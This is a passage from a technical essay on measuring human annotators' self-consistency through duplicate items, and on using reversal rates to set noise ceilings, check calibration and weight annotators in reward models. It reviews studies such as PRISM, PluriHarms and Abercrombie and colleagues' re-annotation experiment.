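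Duplicates differ from gold items, whose correct answers are known in advance. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, included some pairs of identical responses to see whether annotators would recognize them as identical. Unlike duplicates, gold items can catch an annotator who makes the same mistake every time. But on difficult questions, the "known" answer may just be an expert's opinion. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that its human annotators' scores matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time. That figure does not separate slips from settled differences of opinion.

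Projects also use overlap, giving the same item to different annotators. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), two groups marked errors in the same English-to-German machine translations. One group marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment and the other marked 1.00. This difference between groups does not show whether any one annotator would mark the same errors again.

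### Published figures

Few projects publish how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported it. More than half of these were about machine translation, mostly people's judgments of translation quality. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to tell how long annotators waited before labeling an item again, and many others repeated items in the same session, when people may still remember their answers. In one study of matching words between a text and its translation, annotators became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from a week to a month.

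Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 texts and labelled them again two weeks later. The labelling involved four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive. On average, annotators gave the same label 74.2% of the time. The rate would probably be higher on ordinary texts, because the researchers had picked ones that earlier annotators disagreed about. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, but chance alone could produce most of that spread.

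Self-agreement figures are even harder to find for the pairwise preferences that developers use to train reward models. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to one of their own questions. Only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

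If the other 24 were all reversals, the reversal rate would be 0.32, similar to the rate for close lottery pairs. The true rate may be lower, because participants could also say the answers were about the same, and a switch to that option counts as a mismatch.

People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". The logit model predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. Ten people are also too few to represent annotators in general.

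Ratings can look more stable than choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, while ratings from different annotators differed by more than a point in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

### Similar prompts instead of duplicates

When a dataset has no planned duplicates, researchers can look for items that happen to be similar. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts, and called an annotator inconsistent on a pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

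The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and on 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. In one of their examples, the same person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

These percentages are not reversal rates, because similar prompts can deserve different scores. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite each original prompt at 11 levels of harm, so two prompts on the same subject could differ in harmfulness by design. Only seven pairs in PluriHarms were similar enough for the analysis, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. In one of these pairs, one prompt was a question about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils.

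The researchers counted 240 cases as inconsistent, but about 106 of these seem to be people who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Even some of these differences may not be noise. Two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor had average scores of 80 and 65, so annotators as a group treated one wording as worse.

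A more serious problem with the PRISM figure is that many of the pairs it counts as inconsistent have different responses. Participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, and they could like one response more than another without being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues' main analysis covered 683 similar pairs and classed 136 (19.9%) as inconsistent. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136, but the responses were identical in only 65.

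The median annotator's inconsistency rate of 56.4% is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. It is much closer to the 54.9% that Ghafouri and colleagues report for a larger set of 43,933 pairs (about 31 per person) at the same similarity cutoff. A participant who had six conversations and scored four responses to each opening prompt would produce 36 pairs with identical prompts, so most of the larger set is probably pairs of different responses to the same prompt. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which suggests that differences between the responses cause the inconsistency.

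Exact duplicates give very different results. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the original paper on the data, describes 44 cases in which a participant scored identical responses to the same prompt. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median difference of 1. Different people's scores for identical responses differed by 35.4 points on average. But in nearly all of the 44 cases, a single prompt had produced the same response more than once, so the participant was probably looking at both copies and could give them matching scores. The 5.8-point average therefore likely understates the noise.

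Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 exact duplicates, but they selected ones whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, so their examples cannot show how common such differences are. They describe the ratings as coming from separate occasions, which may not be right. After the opening turn, each participant rated two responses from the same model at every turn (*PRISM-X*, 2026), so two identical responses could easily have appeared side by side. In that case, the different scores might reflect carelessness but not a change of opinion over time.

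Using similar items instead of exact duplicates overstates noise, even when the answers are yes or no. Suppose an annotator would call one prompt harmful 95% of the time and a similar one 70% of the time. If she sees the same prompt twice, her answers will differ 26% of the time, averaged over the two prompts. If she sees each prompt once, they will differ 32% of the time. The less alike the prompts are, the larger this error can become. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decisions on repeated phrases at least 99% of the time. When the phrases compared were only 50% similar, agreement on how the words were connected fell sharply, because the phrases were no longer the same.

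### The effect of filtering in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict (harmful or not) on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They used a different measure of inconsistency here, one that needs no duplicates or similar pairs. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and divided how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts.

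Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than those with above-median ratios. Li and colleagues also repeatedly drew panels of five annotators. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Even this may be unusually high, because the researchers deliberately took 64% of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can easily change a majority.

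The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency. An annotator who rates every prompt about child harm at 95, whether it asks how to prevent abuse or how to commit it, will have a ratio close to zero, while one who distinguishes between the prompts will have a higher ratio. The filter could therefore remove some of the most careful annotators, and it would favor people who react only to the topic. That might also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings.

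Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which PluriHarms prompts were equivalent, and that seven pairs are too few to generalize from. They also cannot tell from the ratings whether someone has no opinion or a very unstable one. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model, and recommend reviewing annotators' work before excluding anyone.

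### Removing inconsistent annotators

Projects that do exclude people for failing duplicates often have too few duplicates to do it fairly. Suppose an annotator's true reversal rate is 0.25, which is ordinary for both lottery choices and difficult labels. If she answers ten duplicates, she has a 22% chance of reversing on at least four of them and an 8% chance of reversing on at least five. A project that removes everyone with four or more reversals will therefore lose more than a fifth of its ordinary annotators. The rule also has to catch people who answer at random, whose true rate is 0.5:

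| Remove anyone who reverses on | Chance of removing someone with r = 0.25 | Chance of removing someone with r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more of 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 5 or more of 10 | 8% | 62% |
| 8 or more of 20 | 10% | 87% |
| 16 or more of 40 | 3% | 92% |

In a project with 95 ordinary annotators and five who answer at random, removing everyone with four or more reversals on ten duplicates would exclude about 21 of the ordinary annotators and four of the random ones. More than 80% of the people removed would be doing their job normally. Raising the threshold to five would keep most of those 21 ordinary annotators, but nearly two of the five random ones would remain. Only using more duplicates would reduce both kinds of mistake. With 40 duplicates and the same 40% threshold, the project would exclude two or three ordinary annotators and usually catch all or nearly all of the random ones.

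These calculations assume that everyone's duplicates are equally difficult. If they are not, a careful annotator can easily look careless. Suppose one annotator gets ten duplicates as hard as Wakker and colleagues' close lottery pairs (r = 0.33), and another, equally careful, gets ten as easy as the fillers in that study (r = 0.16). The first has a 43% chance of at least four reversals, compared with 6% for the second. A project that sends its hardest items to its best annotators would be especially likely to remove those annotators.

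It is fairer to give everyone the same duplicates, or at least the same mix of easy and hard ones, though the two options in a pair can still seem closer to one person than to another. Repeated reversals on duplicates with an obvious answer are better evidence of inattention than reversals on hard ones.

A strict consistency check also rewards shortcuts. An annotator who always picks the longer of two answers, without reading either, will never reverse her choice. Swapping the answers' positions on the screen will not catch her, because the same answer is still longer. If the project removes people who think about close calls and sometimes change their minds, it will end up with a larger share of annotators like her.

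Gold items won't catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer unless the shorter answer is right often enough. If the longer answer is right in 70% of the gold pairs, she will score 70%, the same rate at which Yan and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with experts. Researchers can lower her score to 50% by choosing gold pairs in which the longer answer is right half the time. They can do the same for other likely shortcuts, such as preferring bullet points or a confident tone. Alternatively, they can check whether length alone predicts nearly all of her answers to ordinary items.

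Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a consistency check that does not repeat any questions. If an annotator prefers answer A to B and B to C, she should also prefer A to C. Since every pair is new, she cannot pass by remembering her earlier answers. But the check is less sensitive than a duplicate. Only two of the eight possible combinations of three choices are inconsistent, so someone who chooses by coin toss will fail 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a duplicate. An annotator who always chooses the longer answer will pass this check too.

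### Separating noise from disagreement

Duplicates are more useful for finding out how much of the disagreement between annotators is noise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two annotators choose option A on the same item. The algebra is the same as for one person whose choice probability drifts between sessions, with two people in place of the two sessions:

disagreement between the annotators − their average reversal rate = (p₁ − p₂)².

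Suppose Ruth prefers the first of two chatbot answers 90% of the time and Daniel prefers it 40% of the time. If each of them answers once, they disagree with probability

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

Ruth's reversal rate is 0.18 and Daniel's is 0.48, so their average is 0.33. Subtracting this from their disagreement rate of 0.58 leaves 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 difference between their probabilities. More than half of their disagreement therefore comes from noise, even though they favor different answers.

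These probabilities are unknown, but both rates can be estimated by averaging over many items. The remainder is then the average squared difference between the two annotators' probabilities. The overlapping items and the duplicates can be different items, as long as both are random samples from the same queue.

Abercrombie and colleagues report both kinds of agreement for each of their four tasks, so we can do this subtraction with their results. The annotators spotted offensive posts, labelled the sentiment of a text, and decided whether one sentence followed from another (entailment) and whether a word referred to anything (anaphora).

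| Task | Disagreement between annotators | Changed own label | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 33.3% | 25.8% | 7.5 points |

Across the four tasks, annotators' inconsistency with themselves accounts for more than three quarters of the disagreement between them. For offensive language, the remainder implies that two annotators typically differed by about 25 percentage points in how likely they were to call a post offensive. (Sentiment and entailment have three possible labels, so for those tasks the remainder is half the sum of the squared differences for each label.)

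The largest remainder is for entailment, which sounds like a matter of logic, though one might expect people to differ most over what is offensive. Perhaps the annotators had different but stable ideas of what it means for one sentence to follow from another. With 50 texts per task and 16 annotators, the estimates are rough. They also do not describe the tasks in general, because the researchers chose contentious texts.

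Abercrombie and colleagues had suggested a similar way of reading the two figures. An item is probably subjective if annotators disagree with each other but not with themselves, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. To test this, they had two experts label each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' labels did not match the pattern of agreement, but the test was weak because the experts agreed poorly with each other.

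Drift in the annotators' judgments between the two rounds raises their reversal rates and makes the remainder too small, while memory of their first answers lowers the rates and makes the remainder too large.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) contains an extreme example of change between rounds. Two annotators scored the same 250 texts for subjectivity twice. In the second round, their scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but their correlation with their own first-round scores was only 0.58 for one and 0.42 for the other. If both had kept the same opinions and the same amount of noise, the correlation between them could not have exceeded about 0.49. They must have changed their standards or become much less noisy, so their self-agreement is a poor guide to the noise in their second-round scores.

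Such changes are not necessarily bad, because an annotator who has learned to recognize something she used to miss should give a different label the second time. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examined how the work affects annotators by having them label the same texts before and after a longer annotation job. To measure noise separately from learning, a project can place both copies of some items within the same stage of training.

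Large projects can use statistical models to divide the variation in labels more finely. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of items, stable differences between annotators, and the tendency of particular annotators to agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, stable differences between annotators mattered a great deal, and ambiguous items did not account for most of the disagreement. But these models need some duplicates, or further assumptions, to distinguish an annotator's settled but unusual opinion about one item from a slip.

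## Using the measured noise in a reward model

A reward model gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which output a person will choose. Developers usually judge the model by how often those predictions are right. Even a perfect model would sometimes be wrong, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Developers can use the measured reversal rate to estimate how accurate a model could be and to check whether its confidence is realistic. They need further assumptions to set β or to weight annotators.

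### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting a person's next answer. A model given the person's exact choice probability p for every pair would do best by always predicting the more likely answer. On each pair, it would be right with probability q, the larger of p and 1 − p. The ceiling for a set of pairs is the average of q. We can't calculate this average from the reversal rate alone, but we can bound it.

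The lower end comes from a very simple rule, which is to predict that she will repeat her last answer. This rule is right 1 − r of the time. Predicting her more likely answer is at least as accurate, because on any one pair

q − (1 − r) = (1 − q)(2q − 1),

which can't be negative when q is between 0.5 and 1. The difference is zero only if q is 0.5 or 1. The ceiling is therefore exactly 1 − r when every pair is either a coin flip for her or a certainty.

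For the upper end, we can rewrite r = 2q(1 − q) as (q − 1/2)² = (1 − 2r)/4. In a set of pairs whose average reversal rate is r, the average of (q − 1/2)² is then also (1 − 2r)/4. The average of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of their average square, so the average of q is at most

(1 + √(1 − 2r))/2.

The ceiling reaches this value when all the pairs are equally hard. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the ceiling is 1 − arccos(√ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between her hidden impressions on two showings.

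| Reversal rate | Lower end | Normally distributed gaps | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 0.18 | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 67% | 75% | 79% |

Showing each pair four times can narrow the range. We predict each answer from the majority of the other three. The prediction is right for all four answers when they match, for three of the four in a three-to-one split, and for none in a two-to-two split. With r = 0.25 and equally hard pairs, these predictions are right 81% of the time, which raises the lower end of the range from 75% to 81%. If half of the pairs are coin flips and the rest are certain, the lower end stays at 75%.

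Cover and Hart derived the same bounds in 1967 for a classifier that gives each new case the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the two cases are practically identical, so the classifier errs when two independent labels of the same case disagree. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) notes that this error is at most twice the lowest achievable error. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the inequality in the other direction, to estimate the lowest error rate an eavesdropper could achieve when guessing from encrypted traffic which website someone is visiting.

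The accuracy ceiling is lower for a model that has no information about who is answering. The rate at which two different annotators disagree then takes the place of r. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators changed 25.6% of their own labels for offensive language and disagreed with each other on 31.7%. The maximum accuracy is therefore between 74% and 85% for a model that uses each annotator's habits, and between 68% and 80% for one that gives everyone the same prediction.

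*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences between chatbot answers, and describes this as approaching their test–retest consistency of 73.9%. But that consistency is only the lower end of the range for the ceiling on the model's accuracy, and the upper end is 85%. The model was right 84% of the time on the half of the comparisons where it was most confident, which implies about 62% on the rest. The pairs therefore probably varied in difficulty, which would put the ceiling somewhat below 85%. The 73.9% is also imprecise, because it comes from 46 repeated comparisons and has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

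A developer should calculate the ceiling from the reversal rate without correcting for lapses, since no model can predict a random answer. But if annotators remembered their first answers, the rate will be too low and the ceiling too high. If a model scores well above the upper end of the ceiling's estimated range, then probably either it was trained on the test answers or the repeats were noisier than the answers it had to predict.

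### Comparing predicted and observed reversals

A reward model can predict choices accurately and still assign probabilities that are far too extreme. To check for this, a developer can keep both copies of each repeated pair out of the training data, then use the model to compute the probability, p̂, that the person picks option A. The reversal rate the model implies is the average of 2p̂(1 − p̂), which the developer compares with the observed rate.

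If people reverse more often than the model implies, the model is overconfident. Suppose it gives one option a 95% chance on every pair, which implies a reversal rate of 0.095, but the observed rate is 0.25. The model's score gaps correspond to an x of 2.94, while the observed rate corresponds to an x of 1.76 if all pairs are equally hard, so the gaps should shrink to at most 60% of their current size. A model can easily become overconfident in this way because most training pairs have only one answer, and a flexible model can fit each answer almost perfectly by making the gaps very large.

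If people reverse less often than the model implies, its noise term has absorbed something consistent. The model may lack a feature that matters to people, or it may treat people with different preferences as if they were one noisy person. Suppose it predicts a 70% chance of A for a group of pairs, and people do pick A 70% of the time. The implied reversal rate is 0.42. If the true choice probabilities vary around 70% with variance v, the real rate is

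r = 0.42 − 2v.

An observed rate of 0.30 means that v is 0.06, so the true probabilities typically differ from the model's 70% by about 24 percentage points.

The developer needs to add the missing features or let the scores differ between people. Raising β would be wrong here, because bringing the implied rate down to 0.30 that way would make the model predict A with 82% confidence, although people pick A only 70% of the time.

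The two problems can also cancel out, so an overconfident model that ignores differences between people may imply exactly the right reversal rate. It is therefore worth checking separately that about 70% of the answers the model predicts with 70% confidence are right. A model that passes this test at every confidence level can imply too many reversals but, except by chance, not too few.

### A worked case with slot machines

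Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, made this comparison with people choosing between two slot machines. In an explore-exploit decision, a person can take the option that looks best so far or try another to learn more about it. The machines' average payouts differed by 4 to 20 points, and each machine's payouts had a standard deviation of 8 points. In each game, the computer dictated the first four choices, which let the researchers control what the participant knew about each machine. The participant then made either one or six free choices, and Wang and Wilson analysed only the first.

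Each game came back several minutes later with the same four opening choices and payouts, and the participants didn't know about the repeats. Of the 80 students who took part, the researchers excluded 15 who did not reliably find the better machine, although including them did not change the main results. The other 65 played an average of 65 pairs of repeated games, and the session took about 23 minutes.

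Wang and Wilson estimated how often people chose the machine with the lower average payout so far (p). They estimated p separately for each difference in payouts and each way of dividing the four opening plays (two and two, or three and one). If everything else about a choice were random, the reversal rate should have been the average of 2p(1 − p). People reversed significantly less often than that, whether they had one free choice or six. Something about the opening plays that the prediction left out must have influenced both of their answers in the same way. As a check, the researchers simulated people whose noise was entirely random, and those reversal rates matched the prediction.

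To measure the missing influence, they fitted a logit-style model with two noise terms. One kept the same value when a game was repeated, and the other took a new value each time. The first term, which they call deterministic noise, accounted for about 14% of the noise variance (95% interval 5% to 29%).

The true share may be higher. When the researchers tested the method on simulated data, it recovered the random noise almost exactly but underestimated the standard deviation of the repeating noise by about 32%. A rough correction raises the share from 14% to about 26%. The remainder may not be purely random either, since it could include the effects of earlier games or of where people happened to look, as Wang and Wilson point out.

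Another of their tests is especially relevant to reward models. When they removed a known influence from their model, namely how much the participant had learned about each machine, the estimate of the repeating noise rose and the estimate of the random noise stayed the same. They could not have separated the two if they had shown each game only once.

A developer can do the same with a reward model by adding a term δ for each combination of person and pair:

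log-odds of picking A = β × (score of A − score of B) + δ.

The δ for a given person and pair is the same on every showing. If the δs vary a lot across people and pairs, the reward scores are missing something that consistently affects people's choices. The developer can't tell from the repeats what it is, but can look for features shared by the pairs with large δs.

### Turning reversal rates into weights

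When a reward model sets β to 1, its score gaps are already scaled by β, so the repeated questions serve only to check the size of those gaps. Before converting a reversal rate into β for other models, a developer has to fix the scale of the rewards and should correct the rate for lapses.

To give annotators different values of β, the developer must also assume that the options are equally far apart for all of them. Ruth and Daniel, who reversed 18% and 32% of the time, would then have x values of 2.20 and 1.39. Suppose each of them answers a new pair once, and we initially think either option is equally likely to be better. Ruth's answer alone would make the odds 9 to 1 that her choice is better, and Daniel's alone would make the odds 4 to 1 that his is. If they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that Ruth picked the better option. Log-odds add across independent answers, so x is the natural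 weight for each vote, and Ruth's vote counts 1.6 times as much as Daniel's.

Their answers can also be used to test the assumption. If Ruth and Daniel always prefer the same option and the pairs are equally hard, they should disagree

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%

of the time. On pairs where they prefer opposite options, they should disagree 74% of the time. If their actual disagreement rate is 40%, they prefer opposite options on about 29% of the pairs. In that case, giving Ruth more weight would not just reduce noise, but would also favour her preferences over his.

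*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses a simpler weight. Its ten participants chose which actions a robot should take in 1,800 scenarios, and answered 20 of them twice. Each participant's weight is the share of their decisions about individual actions that stayed the same the second time. The benchmark tests how well AI models predict each participant's choices, and the weights affect only the average score.

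Weights proportional to self-agreement do little to separate careful people from careless ones. Self-agreement of 82% and 68% would give Ruth only 1.2 times Daniel's weight. Someone who picked one of five actions at random each time would make the same decision about 68% of the actions on average, because most actions go unselected both times. Under the logit model, that person should get a weight of zero.

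### Other ways to estimate β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates β by giving people a known reward to pursue. Seven people did navigation tasks on a grid, answering five comparisons and giving five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of the functions and tested it on the fifth. Using the estimate instead of setting β to 1 improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were awkward. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

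The paper also explains why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If a person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits their choices as well as any other reward, whatever β the algorithm assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The algorithm then assigns high probability to a reward that explains the mistake.

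The researchers acknowledge that it may be difficult to get someone to adopt the assigned reward that calibration requires. People may also be more or less careful when pursuing an assigned goal than when expressing their own preferences. Repeating questions on the real task requires no assigned goal, and the two methods work well together. If calibration gives a β of 0.5 per point and the person reverses 25% of equally hard real choices, the real options differ by about 3.5 points for that person, assuming they are equally noisy in both tasks.

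In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the rewards and every worker's β together, without using questions with known answers. Their method gives a high β to workers who agree with the rewards that best explain everyone's answers, and can give a negative β to workers who tend to choose the worse option. To fix the scale, they centre the rewards on zero and set their typical size to 1.

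On a dataset where 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for a model that treated all workers alike. The gain may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed obvious questions. Modelling reliability helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of all workers.

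People can reasonably disagree about which chatbot response is better, whereas a question about age has a correct answer. Joint estimation would give a low β to a worker with unusual but stable tastes, but repeated questions can reveal that the worker is consistent. A β near zero implies that the worker reverses about 50% of their choices when asked again. If they reverse only 10%, they are not answering at random, and the developer should find out why they disagree with the other workers.

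*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as thinking that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The method then sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. The researchers simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A language model trained with the variable β gave correct answers 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% when β was fixed.

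The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. The improvement was over 80 percentage points for 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%.

The low β in this method represents distrust, not measured noise. If each annotator chose the biased answer 75% of the time, the reversal rate would be 0.375. If three quarters of the annotators always chose it and the rest never did, the rate would be zero. The method would treat both groups the same, but repeating the questions would show whether the biased answers were occasional errors or consistent ones.

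### Consistent but biased annotators

An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either one never reverses, so she would get a very large weight. Even if we set her x to 3.2, the lower bound for 40 comparisons without a reversal, her vote outweighs those of two annotators like Daniel, whose votes count 1.39 each. When the longer answer is worse, the developer may therefore follow her vote over those of two people who read both answers.

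The reversal rate can't distinguish the best annotator from the worst. In Shejole and colleagues' model, an annotator with β = 1 usually picks the better option and one with β = −1 usually picks the worse one, yet both reverse equally often. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. That annotator can still be highly consistent.

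*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of monitoring annotators and describes duplicate questions as making annotators the experts who assess their own work. An annotator who consistently makes the same mistake will pass that assessment, so a developer also needs outside evidence, such as gold items or a conversation about how the annotator understood the instructions.

Without such evidence, it is safer to use reversal rates only to lower an annotator's weight. An annotator who reverses far more often than others on the same pairs can count for less, if there are enough duplicates to be sure of the difference. One who never reverses should count no more than the average annotator.
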